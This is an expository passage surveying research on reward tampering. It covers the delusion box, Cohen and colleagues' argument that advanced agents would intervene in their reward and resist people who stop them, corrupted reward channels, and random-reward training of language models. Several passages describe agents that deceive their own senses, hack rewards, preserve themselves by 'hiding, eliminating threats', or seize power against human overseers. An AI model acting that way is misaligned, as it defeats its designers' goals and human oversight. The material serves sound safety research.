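The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued early on that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, and so would not do what its users were trying to train it to do. The wiki entry *Delusion Box* recounts this argument and compares it with a later one by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau. Their paper *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) considers what four kinds of agent would do if they could alter their own input.

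"Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents" divides the environment into an inner environment and a delusion box, which stands for any mechanism that lets an agent change what reaches its senses. At every step, the agent sends an ordinary action to the inner environment and a small program to the box. The inner environment returns an observation, which may include a reward. The box runs the program on this observation and passes the result to the agent. The initial program leaves the observation unchanged, but the agent can replace it with any other, such as one that turns every reward into 1.

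A reinforcement-learning agent such as AIXI will do exactly that once it is confident enough that the box exists. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects in a world with a box if it leaves the box alone. Rewards run from 0 to 1. Using the box is worth at least P · 1, even if the attempt earns nothing in worlds without a box. Leaving it alone is worth at most P · r̄ + (1 − P) · 1, even if the agent would get perfect rewards in every world without one. Using the box is therefore better whenever

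P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

An agent that averages 0.5 by honest work will use the box by the time P passes 0.67. One that averages 0.9 may wait until P passes 0.91.

A goal-seeking agent gets its utility once, when its observations show that it has reached some goal, and each step of delay halves that utility. It will use the box if false observations can satisfy the goal sooner than real work can. If the work takes ten steps and two false observations would suffice, Ring and Orseau's condition requires a P of only 1/256. A prediction-seeking agent gets utility each time it correctly predicts its next input, so it programs the box to produce an easily predictable sequence. Both agents have to give up true observations of the world to benefit from the box, while the reinforcement-learning agent can overwrite only the reward and leave the rest of its observation intact.

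Only the knowledge-seeking agent leaves the box alone most of the time. It tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can, and it learns nothing about the inner environment from input it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau argue this for an ideal version that already knows the true environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly. They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Such an agent would avoid this failure, but nobody could give it a task by rewarding it.

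Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and support them with "arguments", which they distinguish from theorems and proofs. The arguments rest mainly on the assumption that an agent's utility depends on what comes out of the box. An agent that cared about the inner environment itself would gain nothing by deceiving its senses. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* proposes this remedy. It defines utility on the agent's model of the world, which then has to be accurate.

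Ring and Orseau also assume that the agent has explored enough to be nearly certain that the box exists. The good enough effect can prevent this exploration, since AIXI may never try the action that would reveal the box. The delusion-box argument therefore describes what AIXI does once it knows about the box, but leaves open whether AIXI will find it.

In this first version, using the box also has no drawback, because the inner environment cannot read or alter the program in the box and the agent cannot die. Ring and Orseau then make the agent mortal by letting the inner environment overwrite its code. In their simplest case, the only alternative to the original code is a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to output 0. The reinforcement-learning agent can get a reward of 1 from the box at every step while its code is intact, but the reward is 0 once the simpleton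 replaces it. The reinforcement-learning agent's best policy is therefore the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to keep its original code.

This equivalence holds only because the simpleton's reward of 0 is the lowest possible. If rewards ran from −1 to 0, an agent that became a simpleton would receive the maximum reward forever, so it would have no reason to protect itself.

A survival agent may still need great ability, since it has to foresee and prevent whatever might change its code. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeking agent could first reach safety by hiding, eliminating threats and negotiating, and then turn to the box. Intelligence is therefore still useful to an agent that deceives itself with the box, but the agent uses it to preserve itself instead of to do the designer's task.

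Such an agent's score under Υ would depend on where the tester counts the reward. An inner environment and a box together form one environment, which Υ includes if it is computable and its total rewards stay within the bound. Suppose a player in the coin game always guesses "zero" and programs a box to report a win every time. The player's value is 1, the maximum, if the reward is counted after the box, as it is in Υ, but only 0.25, the share of rounds it really wins, if the reward is counted at the table. Finding and using the box therefore counts as success under Υ. This is correct within Legg and Hutter's definitions, because the box is part of the environment and the reward is whatever reaches the agent.

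### The message and what it refers to

A goal system that computes reward from the true state of the world prevents the agent from changing its reward by covering its own eyes, but the agent still has to receive the reward as a message. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that this step alone gives an agent a reason to interfere. They consider an idealised agent that learns its goal from observations, and find that it can never distinguish the message from what the message refers to.

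Michael Cohen illustrates the setting with a "magic box" in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. The box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. This is an ideal goal system because its assessment is never in doubt. A camera films the display, a program reads the number, and the agent receives that number as its reward.

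The agent might have two hypotheses about its reward, one that it equals the number on the display and the other that it equals the number the program reads from the camera image. As long as nobody interferes, these numbers are the same, so both hypotheses assign the same probability to every reward. The rule for updating weights therefore keeps the ratio between their weights constant, however many rewards the agent receives without interference.

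The agent could test the display hypothesis against the camera hypothesis by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If it then receives a 1 while the display shows a different number, the weight of the display hypothesis falls to zero. When nothing blocks the camera's view of the display, both hypotheses predict the same reward, so the agent can't rule out the camera hypothesis in a similar way.

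Whether the card is worth trying depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose 1,000 steps remain and ordinary work gives a reward of 0.6 per step. If the display hypothesis is right, trying the card wastes one step and loses 0.6. If the camera hypothesis is right, the agent can keep the card there and get 1 instead of 0.6 at every step, a gain of 400. Trying the card therefore raises expected total reward if the agent gives the camera hypothesis a weight above about 0.0015. An agent that maximizes only its next reward would need a weight above 0.6.

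This calculation assumes that nobody takes the card away. People who wanted the agent to do its work would take the card away, so the agent would gain by preventing them. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) had already reviewed the arguments that AIXI would seek arbitrary power to intervene in the provision of its own reward. Cohen and Hutter conclude in an article for a general audience, *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* (The Conversation), that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement-learning agent would probably be incompatible with the survival of humanity.

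That conclusion rests on six assumptions. An advanced agent must be at least as good as a human at forming hypotheses about its environment, including where its rewards come from. It must weigh the benefits and drawbacks of experiments rationally. It must not begin with a strong bias against the camera hypothesis, and experiments such as the one with the card must have only minor drawbacks. Finally, there must be some way for the agent to secure its rewards, and the agent must be able to beat the people who try to stop it.

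Whether the assumption about bias holds depends heavily on the agent's situation. Under a simplicity prior, the trial in the example with 1,000 steps is worth running only if the camera hypothesis is at most 9 bits longer than the display hypothesis. With a million steps, the limit is 19 bits. For an agent that has only ever played chess on a simulated board, "the world is a chessboard and winning brings reward" is a very short hypothesis. A rival hypothesis that describes the Earth, a computer on it and a memory cell that records wins would be far more than 19 bits longer. Cohen accepts that the assumption probably fails for such an agent. An agent that works in the real world already needs a model of computers and cameras, so the camera hypothesis may be only slightly longer than the display hypothesis, or even shorter.

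One objection is that trained systems do not aim at reward. *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) calls an agent a reward optimizer only if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. A reward optimizer that is rewarded for eating pizza, for example, would rather have the reward without the pizza than the pizza without the reward. The essay denies that training normally produces such agents, and a later note limits this claim to model-free policy-gradient methods. In these methods reward adjusts the policy directly, which doesn't settle what the resulting policy pursues. The objection doesn't apply to AIXI, whose rule for choosing actions explicitly maximises expected reward.

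Cohen's reply concerns agents that must learn new tasks while in use. Suppose an agent gets fifty plays of each of many unfamiliar video games. To do well, it must form ideas about what earns points, test them and act on the results. Cohen regards this as deliberately pursuing reward, whatever the agent's deeper motive. The reply is strong for agents that receive their goals through rewards, as Legg and Hutter's do, but weaker for a system that has finished training and receives no further rewards.

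People are another counterexample, since many refuse a drug they expect to feel better than anything else. Cohen answers that humans are not pure reinforcement learners, because some of what they want is innate. On that account, people refuse the drug because part of their goal did not come through a channel they could tamper with.

Cohen and colleagues discuss five approaches that might avoid the problem, and their concerns about each. A myopic agent looks only a short way ahead, so it has less to gain from tampering, as the card example shows, but it is also less useful for long projects. Imitation learning copies what a person would do. Quantilization picks at random from the better part of a set of ordinary actions instead of taking the best action. A risk-averse agent avoids actions that might turn out badly. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from human behaviour, but the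 agent still has to observe that behaviour, so the ambiguity between message and referent can return.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter propose combining myopia with a physical barrier. Their variant of AIXI acts in short episodes and tries to maximize only the reward within the current one. During an episode, the computer stays in a sealed room with the human operator who issues the rewards, and opening the door ends the episode. Anything the agent brings about in the outside world therefore comes too late to affect that episode's rewards. The room enforces the boundary that Sutton and Barto draw by definition, but only with respect to the outside world, because the agent can still try to influence the operator inside the room.

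### Agents that the environment computes

The magic box, the camera and the sealed room all leave the agent's own decision rule outside the world. *Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts two imaginary agents. Alexei stands outside his world like someone playing a video game, while Emmy is part of the world she acts in. AIXI is a good theoretical model of Alexei. Emmy also faces dangers inside herself, such as part of her own reasoning starting to pursue a different goal.

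Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), define a measure for agents in Emmy's position. They first move the agent's code and memory into the environment, which can then read and change both. Such an agent can predict that humans will give it new sensors or better code. AIXI cannot predict this even in principle, because none of the environments it considers contains AIXI's own decision rule.

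Moving the code also means that every reinforcement-learning agent has an environment that recognises its code, always gives it a reward of 0 and gives every other agent 1. So no agent can do as well as every other agent in every environment, even in the long run. In Legg and Hutter's framework, an environment receives only an agent's actions, so it cannot treat two agents differently if they act in the same way.

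Orseau and Ring then let the environment run the agent's code as well. The agent no longer has a computer of its own, and how much it can compute depends on what the environment provides. With the letters changed, its value is

V(x₁…xₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) · [γₜ · u(x₁…xₜ) + V(x₁…xₜ)]

Here x₁ is the agent's initial program, and each later x is the content of the agent's part of the environment one step later. ρ gives the probability of each possible next content, and the sum runs over all of them. The utility function u assigns a worth to the whole sequence so far, and γₜ is the weight of step t. The best agent is the initial program with the highest value among those of at most l bits, where l is the length of the longest program the designers are prepared to write.

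The formula contains no actions, observations or rewards. The designers choose x₁, and the environment determines everything after that. The limit of l bits also rules out the look-up table that can earn almost as high a Υ as AIXI, because the table is too large. The formula still has no separate term for learning, but an agent with a short program will usually have to learn as it runs to do well in many possible worlds.

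Orseau and Ring give an example from the Game of Life, a grid on which simple rules turn cells on and off. The agent begins as a square of cells, and u is 1 as long as a pattern inside the square, called its "heart", survives. Moving patterns called gliders can destroy the heart, so a good initial program has to detect and avoid them. The agent may drift away from its original cells, and the boundary between it and its surroundings may blur or disappear. Orseau and Ring say that x₂ and its successors are then better understood as a window on the environment. The window could cover the entire grid, and u could count the cells that are on.

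The only part of the separation that remains is the distinction between the agent and the standard by which somebody judges it. Orseau and Ring note that the best initial program need not represent u in any way. The heart's survival is a score that nobody has to report to the agent, so the tester still counts reward but need not send it to the agent as a signal. A designer might still include an internal reward signal to help the agent learn, but under u that signal would be judged by its results, like any other part of the program.

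Tampering is still possible in this framework. The agent cannot change u, which is a mathematical function and not an object on the grid, but it may be able to change u's input. If u depends only on a display of how well things are going, the best agent may be one that seizes the display. If u depends on the whole grid, altering a display gains the agent nothing in itself. But people who wanted to apply u to the real world would need instruments to supply its input, and the agent could interfere with those.

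Meulemans and colleagues make embedding part of what the agent believes. AIXI considers possible environments, while their agents consider whole universes, each of which includes the agent, the way it learns, and everything around it. The agents predict their own actions as well as their percepts. In the idealised version, which begins with a simplicity prior over all computable universes, reflective oracles allow the agents to predict one another consistently. The oracles give the agents more computing power than any computable universe contains, so the agents believe they are part of their universe but, unlike Orseau and Ring's agents, do not run on its resources.

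Embedded beliefs can change which action has the highest expected reward. Suppose two similar agents each choose whether to cooperate. Each gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 1. An agent that treats its choice as independent of the other's should always defect, since defecting gives it more reward whatever the other does. An embedded agent treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose. If it thinks the other will choose as it does with probability q, cooperating has an expected reward of 0.6q and defecting has an expected reward of 0.2q + (1 − q), so it cooperates when q is above about 0.71.

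Both agents have the same payoff rule, and the embedded one is still a reinforcement learner that tries to maximize its reward. Modelling itself gives it no reason to care what the reward was meant to indicate. It can also form hypotheses about the machinery that delivers its rewards and how that machinery will affect its later behaviour, which may make it better at intervening.

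## Reward as the goal, as evidence of the goal and as a teaching signal

Under Υ, the tester adds up the same rewards that AIXI tries to maximise. A designer can instead reward an agent for something other than the designer's own goal, and an agent with limited abilities often serves that goal better when the two differ.

### The designer's reward and the agent's

Evolution favours animals that leave many offspring, yet animals also find food, play and exploration rewarding in themselves. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked which rewards would serve evolution's standard best. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, developed the resulting optimal-reward framework. It has a fitness function F, which scores an agent's whole lifetime by the designer's standard, and a set of environments with a probability for each.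 The agent learns in these environments from a reward function r, which need not match F. The optimal reward function is

r* = argmaxᵣ E[F(h)]

Here h is the history of a lifetime in which the agent learns from r, and E averages over the environments and chance. One candidate for r gives reward equal to fitness as the agent gains it. The optimal reward function therefore does at least as well as this one by the designer's standard, and may do better.

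Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested the idea on a simulated bird that hunts worms on a grid of nine squares, divided into three dead-end corridors. One worm sits at the end of a corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new one appears at the end of a different corridor. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible. The bird learns from experience how its world works and plans far ahead, but it sees a worm only when it is on the worm's square, and it does not remember which squares it has just searched.

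Sorg and colleagues gave the bird rewards of the form

r = w₁ · (1 if it has just eaten, otherwise 0) + w₂ · (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. The second term is a bonus for novelty. It is 0 for an action the bird took there one step ago and 0.99 for one it last took 100 steps ago. The designer's own reward has w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. A search over other weights produced the best reward in the table, which also includes a bird that moves at random and one that remembers where it has looked.

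| Bird | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 0 | 0 | 0.0060 | 1,200 |
| Designer's reward | 1 | 0 | 0.0000086 | 2 |
| Best reward found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 0.0745 | 14,900 |
| Remembers where it has looked | – | – | 0.1153 | 23,060 |

The bird rewarded only for eating worms ate almost none. It cannot tell a corridor it has just searched from one it hasn't, so it can settle into a routine that never finds another worm, and a reward for eating does nothing to break that routine. The novelty bonus keeps the bird moving between corridors. This partly makes up for its lack of memory, but it still eats about a third fewer worms than a bird that remembers.

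In another version, the bird sees the worm from anywhere but can plan only a limited number of steps ahead. A reward different from the designer's helps at intermediate planning depths. It makes no difference to a bird that does not plan, because that bird acts at random under any reward. It also makes no difference to a bird that plans eight steps ahead, because eight steps are enough to reach the worm from any square. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that the advantage disappears for agents without limits. Given the designer's reward, such an agent already follows a policy that maximizes the expected total of that reward, so another reward can at best lead it to an equally good policy.

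AIXI is an agent of this kind, provided that the designer gives each environment the same weight as AIXI does. A designer who knows more than AIXI could still improve it with a different reward. In the corridor environment that shows the good enough effect, for example, a bonus for exploring would lead AIXI to the payoff it otherwise never finds. The bird's result means that agents people can build may score higher on Υ by pursuing something other than the reward that Υ counts.

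Singh and colleagues' main experiment shows how such a reward can drive learning when the designer's measure gives no guidance. An agent moves around a grid with two boxes in its corners. A closed box contains food, which escapes unless the agent eats it in the step after opening the box. An open box closes again after ten steps on average. In one condition, there is no food for the first 10,000 steps of the agent's 20,000-step life, so its fitness stays at zero during those steps whatever it does.

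Singh and colleagues evaluated 54,000 reward functions. The best one for this condition gave 0.5 or 0.3 for having just eaten, depending on how many boxes were open. It gave −0.05 for most hungry states, but only −0.01 for a hungry state with a box half open. This difference rewards opening a box. The agent therefore spent the half of its life without food playing with the boxes, learned the way to them, and was ready when food appeared. It also learned to run back and forth between the boxes, which brought more food than waiting beside one until it closed.

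Rewarding a means to an end can lead an agent to pursue the means and neglect the end. Some of the 54,000 reward functions produced agents that opened boxes even more often but didn't take the time to eat. Singh and colleagues could detect this because they had a separate fitness function to check against. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy warn in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people want with their beliefs about how to get it.

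### Reward as evidence of a hidden quantity

The bird's designer knows that worms are what matters. An animal has no designer to consult, so its rewards may be its only evidence of what is worth pursuing. Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, a talk at a symposium on philosophy and reinforcement learning, starts from two requirements for whatever serves as reward in people. It must be simple enough for innate signals to provide, because learning rules such as TD need a number at each step. It must also be what people are ultimately trying to get.

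The innate signals set off by food, sex and injury meet the requirement of simplicity. But if people were trying to get the signals themselves, they would value science and love only as means to them, and the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that produces them. Acquired goals, such as proving a famous conjecture or seeing one's children flourish, are more plausible as ultimate goals. But people seem to acquire these goals by learning, and in this framework an agent must already have a goal in order to learn.

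De Font-Reaulx's answer, evidentialism, is that reward signals are evidence about a separate, hidden quantity, "basic value", which the mind estimates and tries to maximise. De Font-Reaulx compares this to sight, where light on the retina changes a person's estimate of how far away a tree is, but the estimate is about the tree and not the retina.

The formal model modifies a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard reinforcement-learning environment, in which what happens next depends only on the present state and action. In an ordinary MDP, the agent learns from the reward r, which also defines its goal. In the evidentialist version, a parameter θ that the agent never observes determines the basic value u_θ(s, a, s′) of taking action a in state s and arriving in s′. The agent receives a signal o, whose probability depends on θ, and updates its beliefs about θ by Bayes' rule, as AIXI updates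 its beliefs about which environment it is in. It estimates a state's value by averaging over its hypotheses about θ. If its model of the signals is correct and the signals are not systematically misleading, its beliefs concentrate on the true θ and its estimates converge to the true values.

A TD learner can do the same without any explicit hypotheses, by using o where the usual rule has r. In a small environment where the agent keeps a separate estimate for each state, a sufficient condition for convergence is that the signal be right on average:

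E[o | s, a, s′] = u_θ*(s, a, s′)

where θ* is the true parameter. Suppose that healthy eating is what has basic value, and that an apple is worth 0.8 and a doughnut 0.2. If apples produce signals of 0.6 and 1.0 equally often, the learner ends up with the right estimate for apples. De Font-Reaulx's failure case is a signal that follows sugar instead of health. If the signal averages 0.4 for apples and 0.9 for doughnuts, the learner comes to prefer doughnuts, and more experience only confirms the mistake.

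One objection is that this is no longer reinforcement learning. De Font-Reaulx replies that the ordinary MDP is a special case of his model, in which the signal always equals the basic value. A second objection is that the view commits him to real values existing in the world. He answers that he defines basic value by its role in the mind, as the quantity that regulates motivation. For example, we can understand someone who tries to maximise holiness even if nothing is holy.

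He also concludes that a rational agent of this kind would not tamper with its own reward signal, because that would deliberately produce misleading evidence about what it wants. This holds for a Bayesian agent that knows where the signal came from, but only because its model separates the signal from the target in advance. The agents in Cohen and colleagues' argument instead have to learn what their goal is, and their experience never rules out that the signal itself is the goal. The conclusion does not hold for the TD version, which performs the same calculation as an ordinary TD learner. If that learner once tries a button that produces a signal of 1, it will raise its estimate for pressing the button, whatever the estimate is supposed to be about.

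### Corrupted and unobserved rewards

Even an agent that treats reward purely as evidence can go badly wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna, Orseau, Hutter and Legg, 2017) models environments in which each state has a true reward and the agent observes a possibly corrupted version of it. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reward. In another, an agent trained on a boat-racing game earned a high score by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets while losing every race.

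If rewards can be corrupted in any way, no agent can learn the true rewards. Every environment has a counterpart in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent behaves identically in both, and its true rewards in the two add up to exactly 1 per step, so an agent that does well in one does badly in the other. Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's regret, which is the true reward it loses compared with the best policy for that environment. They prove that every agent's worst-case regret is at least half the largest possible regret.

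They then make the problem much easier by assuming that only a few states are corrupt, there are no traps, the agent can stay in any state it likes, and high true rewards are common. Even then, an agent that maximises observed reward and one that maximises expected true reward, using observed reward only as evidence, can both come close to the largest possible regret.

Suppose there are ten states where corruption is possible, at most two of them are actually corrupt, and true rewards run from 0.1 to 1. After visiting every state, the evidence-using agent settles in the one that its prior and observations favour. But the same observations are possible in an environment where that state has a true reward of 0.1 and the state that looked worst has a true reward of 1. In that environment the agent receives 0.9 less reward per step than it could, forever, and has no way of discovering this. This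 is the worst case; averaged over its own prior, the evidence-using agent does at least as well as its rival by construction.

The agent learns a state's reward only while it is in that state, so if the state is corrupt, the agent can't check that reward against feedback from elsewhere. As a remedy, Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, which lets the agent learn about one state while it is in another. Suppose there are two states, at most one of them corrupt, and in both the agent receives feedback that the first state's reward is 0 and the second's is 1. This feedback must be true, because it could be false only if both states were corrupt. With ordinary feedback, the agent learns about each state only while in that state, and it can rule out only the possibility that the first state's reward is 1 and the second's is 0.

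In general, the agent can learn every true reward if it can observe each one either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states, where q is the maximum number of corrupt states. A majority of the reports is then always right, and the evidence-using agent's average regret goes to zero. In De Font-Reaulx's everyday example, someone who wants a doughnut reads that it contains 600 calories and wants it less, without eating it. Evidentialism protects an agent to the extent that such independent evidence is available.

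A reward signal can also be accurate but sometimes missing. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) studies agents whose rewards pass through a monitor, which shows either the true reward or nothing. If a human supervisor leaves the room, the agent stops observing rewards, but its task hasn't changed, and its total still includes the rewards the supervisor would have given. An ordinary MDP is the special case in which the monitor always shows the reward, as *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) points out.

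In these environments the agent may have to act to get evidence of its goal. In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), the agent sees what coins are worth only after it presses a button, and it loses reward for as long as monitoring is on. Pressing the button earns nothing, but the agent cannot learn which coin to collect without it. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* removes the signal altogether, so the agent can only estimate its reward through experiments, some of which lose reward.

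Some rewards may never become visible. In Kazemipour and colleagues' example, going right leads to a snake and going up leads to gold bars. Going left leads either to another snake or to a treasure worth more than the gold, but the agent can never see which. Their agent tries enough times to observe the outcome, then assumes the worst and takes the gold. The algorithm combines optimism about rewards seen only a few times with pessimism about those never seen. A separate exploration routine keeps the agent looking despite its pessimism. The algorithm learned faster than an earlier one in four dozen benchmarks.

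Υ does not cover such cases because it counts only rewards that the agent receives as part of a percept. It therefore does not measure whether an agent would continue a task after the rewards for it stopped.

### Reward as a teaching signal

In the cases so far, the agent uses its rewards to find out what to aim at or how to get it. In many practical systems, reward changes the agent's behaviour more directly. Suppose a player in the coin game guesses "one" or "two" with equal probability, and a learning rule raises the probability of whatever guess has just won. If the player guesses "one" and wins, the rule multiplies the probability of "one" by 1.1 and rescales, so the player now guesses "one" 52 per cent of the time. The rule uses the reward, but the player does not have to observe it, predict it or want it. Policy-gradient methods, which researchers use to train neural networks by reinforcement,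 work this way.

*Reward is not the optimization target*, by the AI researcher Alex Turner, treats reward as a teaching signal that strengthens whatever processes in the network led to the rewarded action. If someone rewards a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, those processes are probably about rubbish and bins, so the robot becomes more disposed to notice rubbish and pick it up. Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", which doesn't suggest pleasure. A robot that learns that a button triggers the cognition-updater has no obvious reason to press it, because nothing has yet strengthened a tendency to seek updates.

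One objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that it selects equally for whatever always comes with the reward. If an agent is rewarded only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training equally favours seeking reward, reaching the goal and approaching red things. Similarly, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but most people don't make that their aim.

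Some learning algorithms also provably end up with the policy that maximises reward. Turner answers that the proofs require the agent to try everything. If people learned that way, they would eventually cross the world to take the most rewarding drug, but people can avoid trying it. An agent that already cares about tidying and understands the button has a further reason not to press it, because doing so would change what the agent cares about and leave the rubbish where it is.

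These arguments show that training need not produce reward-seeking, but not that it is unlikely to. Critics reply that a sufficiently knowledgeable network could do well by choosing whatever it expects to earn a high reward, and that training searches for policies that do well. Training on varied tasks strengthens their case, because working out what earns reward helps in every task, while approaching red objects stops helping when the goal changes colour. Turner concedes part of this, writing that training on tasks as different as mazes and sonnets might reinforce thinking about reward, though it would also reinforce doing the tasks.

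Critics also point out that the answer depends on the algorithm. A program that searches through possible futures for the one with the highest reward plainly aims at reward. AIXI is the extreme case, and Turner agrees that it is explicitly a reward-maximiser. It maximises expected reward by construction, and nothing it experiences can change that, so the question of what goals training has given it doesn't arise. The remaining disagreement is whether AIXI is a guide to trained systems. Genewein and colleagues treat Universal AI as the theoretical endpoint of machine intelligence, while Turner knows of no real system trained by reinforcement that has AIXI as its limit.

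### Learning from random rewards

Experiments on language models in 2025 separated the teaching signal from the other roles of reward almost completely. Developers often train such models on mathematics using a program that gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In a common method called GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, and the update makes the answers with above-average rewards more probable and the others less probable. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the program with a coin toss, so that every answer, right or wrong, had a 50 per cent chance of a reward.

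After 300 training steps with rewards assigned by coin toss, the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B had improved from 49.4 to 70.8 per cent on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems. Rewarding correct answers raised its score to 78.5 per cent, and rewarding particular wrong answers raised it by 24.1 points. Coin-toss rewards brought little or no improvement to models from the Llama and OLMo families, and made some of them worse.

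A reward decided by a coin toss gives no evidence about mathematics. It is also useless as a goal, since every policy has the same expected reward. AIXI would come to predict an even chance of reward whatever it did, and would then have no reason to prefer a right answer to a wrong one. The language model changed anyway, because its learning rule acts on each reward whether or not the answer caused it.

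Random rewards push each answer up as often as down, so the improvement in mathematics needs another explanation. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a feature of GRPO that limits how far one round of updates can raise the probability of a word. With a typical limit of 20 per cent, a word's probability can rise from 0.5 to 0.6, but only from 0.01 to 0.012. This could favour habits the model already has. For example, Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code as part of its reasoning, without running it. It did this in 65 per cent of its answers before training and in over 90 per cent afterwards. Before training, it got 60.9 per cent of the answers with code right, against 28.0 per cent of the rest.

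However, writing code more often explains only part of the gain. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, even a model that always wrote code would have scored 60.9 per cent, about 10 points below the actual score.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that the model had seen the test problems before. When they gave it the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word 54.6 per cent of the time, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama3.1-8B. It reproduced none of the problems from a benchmark released later. They then trained the model on newly generated arithmetic problems, and only correct rewards improved its performance steadily. They conclude that random rewards had helped it to retrieve remembered answers.

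Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, tested the clipping explanation by switching clipping off, and the model often still improved. With clipping on, it affected at most 0.2 per cent of words. They also trained a Llama model that had learned from a stronger model's answers, and its accuracy rose from 65.6 to 76.6 per cent in 100 steps before training became unstable. That gain could still come from memorised answers, because both the original Llama model and the stronger model showed signs of having seen the test.

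Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards do less damage to strong models. If n of the G answers in a group are correct, random rewards reduce the push towards correct answers by an average of

n(G − n) / G

compared with accurate rewards. For a group of 16, this is 4 when half the answers are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. But it is exactly the size of the push that accurate rewards would have given, so random rewards leave an average push of zero at every level of ability. The formula helps explain why training is steadier for strong models, but not where their improvement comes from. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, regards the choice between clipping, memorisation and model strength as open, since the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

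Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, trained two versions of the model OLMo-2 7B on the same answers and rewards. One version was saved at the end of the model's general training and the other a little later, after it had begun training on a more selective mixture of texts. Each version wrote a set of answers to newly generated problems, and Mao and colleagues assigned random rewards to them. Both versions then learned from each set, in 16 runs of 500 updates for each combination of version and set.

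| Who wrote the answers | Who learned from them | Accuracy before | Average gain in points | Accuracy in the best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later version | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later version | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later version gained more on average from either set of answers, so the quality of the answers cannot fully explain the result. Memorised solutions cannot fully explain it either, because the problems were new. Mao and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends on what a model can nearly do already. They call this the model's reachability and define it as the best average performance that a given kind and amount of training can produce from its present state.

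The prompt matters too. Another test replaced the problems with random strings of text and kept only the instruction to solve a mathematics problem step by step. A version from further into the later stage of training rose from 20.5 to 68.5 per cent in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, it never got above 23 per cent.

Random rewards teach less than the highest scores suggest. Identifying the run that reached 80 per cent requires a test with the correct answers, and those answers contain the information that the rewards left out. The average gain in that condition was 4.5 points.

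## Which goals a reward signal can express

The reward hypothesis, proposed by the computer scientist Richard Sutton in 2004, holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a number that the agent receives. Most work in reinforcement learning rests on this assumption, as does Υ. Legg and Hutter's informal definition of intelligence refers to goals in general, but Υ includes only goals that an environment can convey through rewards. If some goals cannot be conveyed this way, an agent could fail at all of them without any effect on its Υ score.

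*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) points out that Sutton's reward hypothesis also matters to anyone who wants to build AI. John McCarthy, a founder of the field, described intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If McCarthy and Sutton are both right, solving reinforcement learning is enough to build an intelligent machine.

### Alice's task and Bob's reward

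In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) examine the hypothesis by imagining a designer, Alice, and a learning agent, Bob. Alice has a task in mind and may know far more about the environment than Bob can perceive, but she can convey the task only by writing a reward function, which Bob then learns to maximise. If the hypothesis is true, she should always be able to find a reward function that conveys her task.

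Bob's environment is a Markov decision process with finitely many states. Alice must use Markov rewards, the standard kind in reinforcement learning. Each reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Each of Bob's policies picks a fixed action for every state.

Alice's task can take three forms. She may divide Bob's policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A reward function expresses such a task if all the acceptable policies are optimal and no others are. She may instead rank the policies, for example as excellent, tolerable and dangerous, and leave some pairs unranked. Or she may rank trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions of a fixed length. For example, she may want Bob to reach the goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, a halfway point within twenty.

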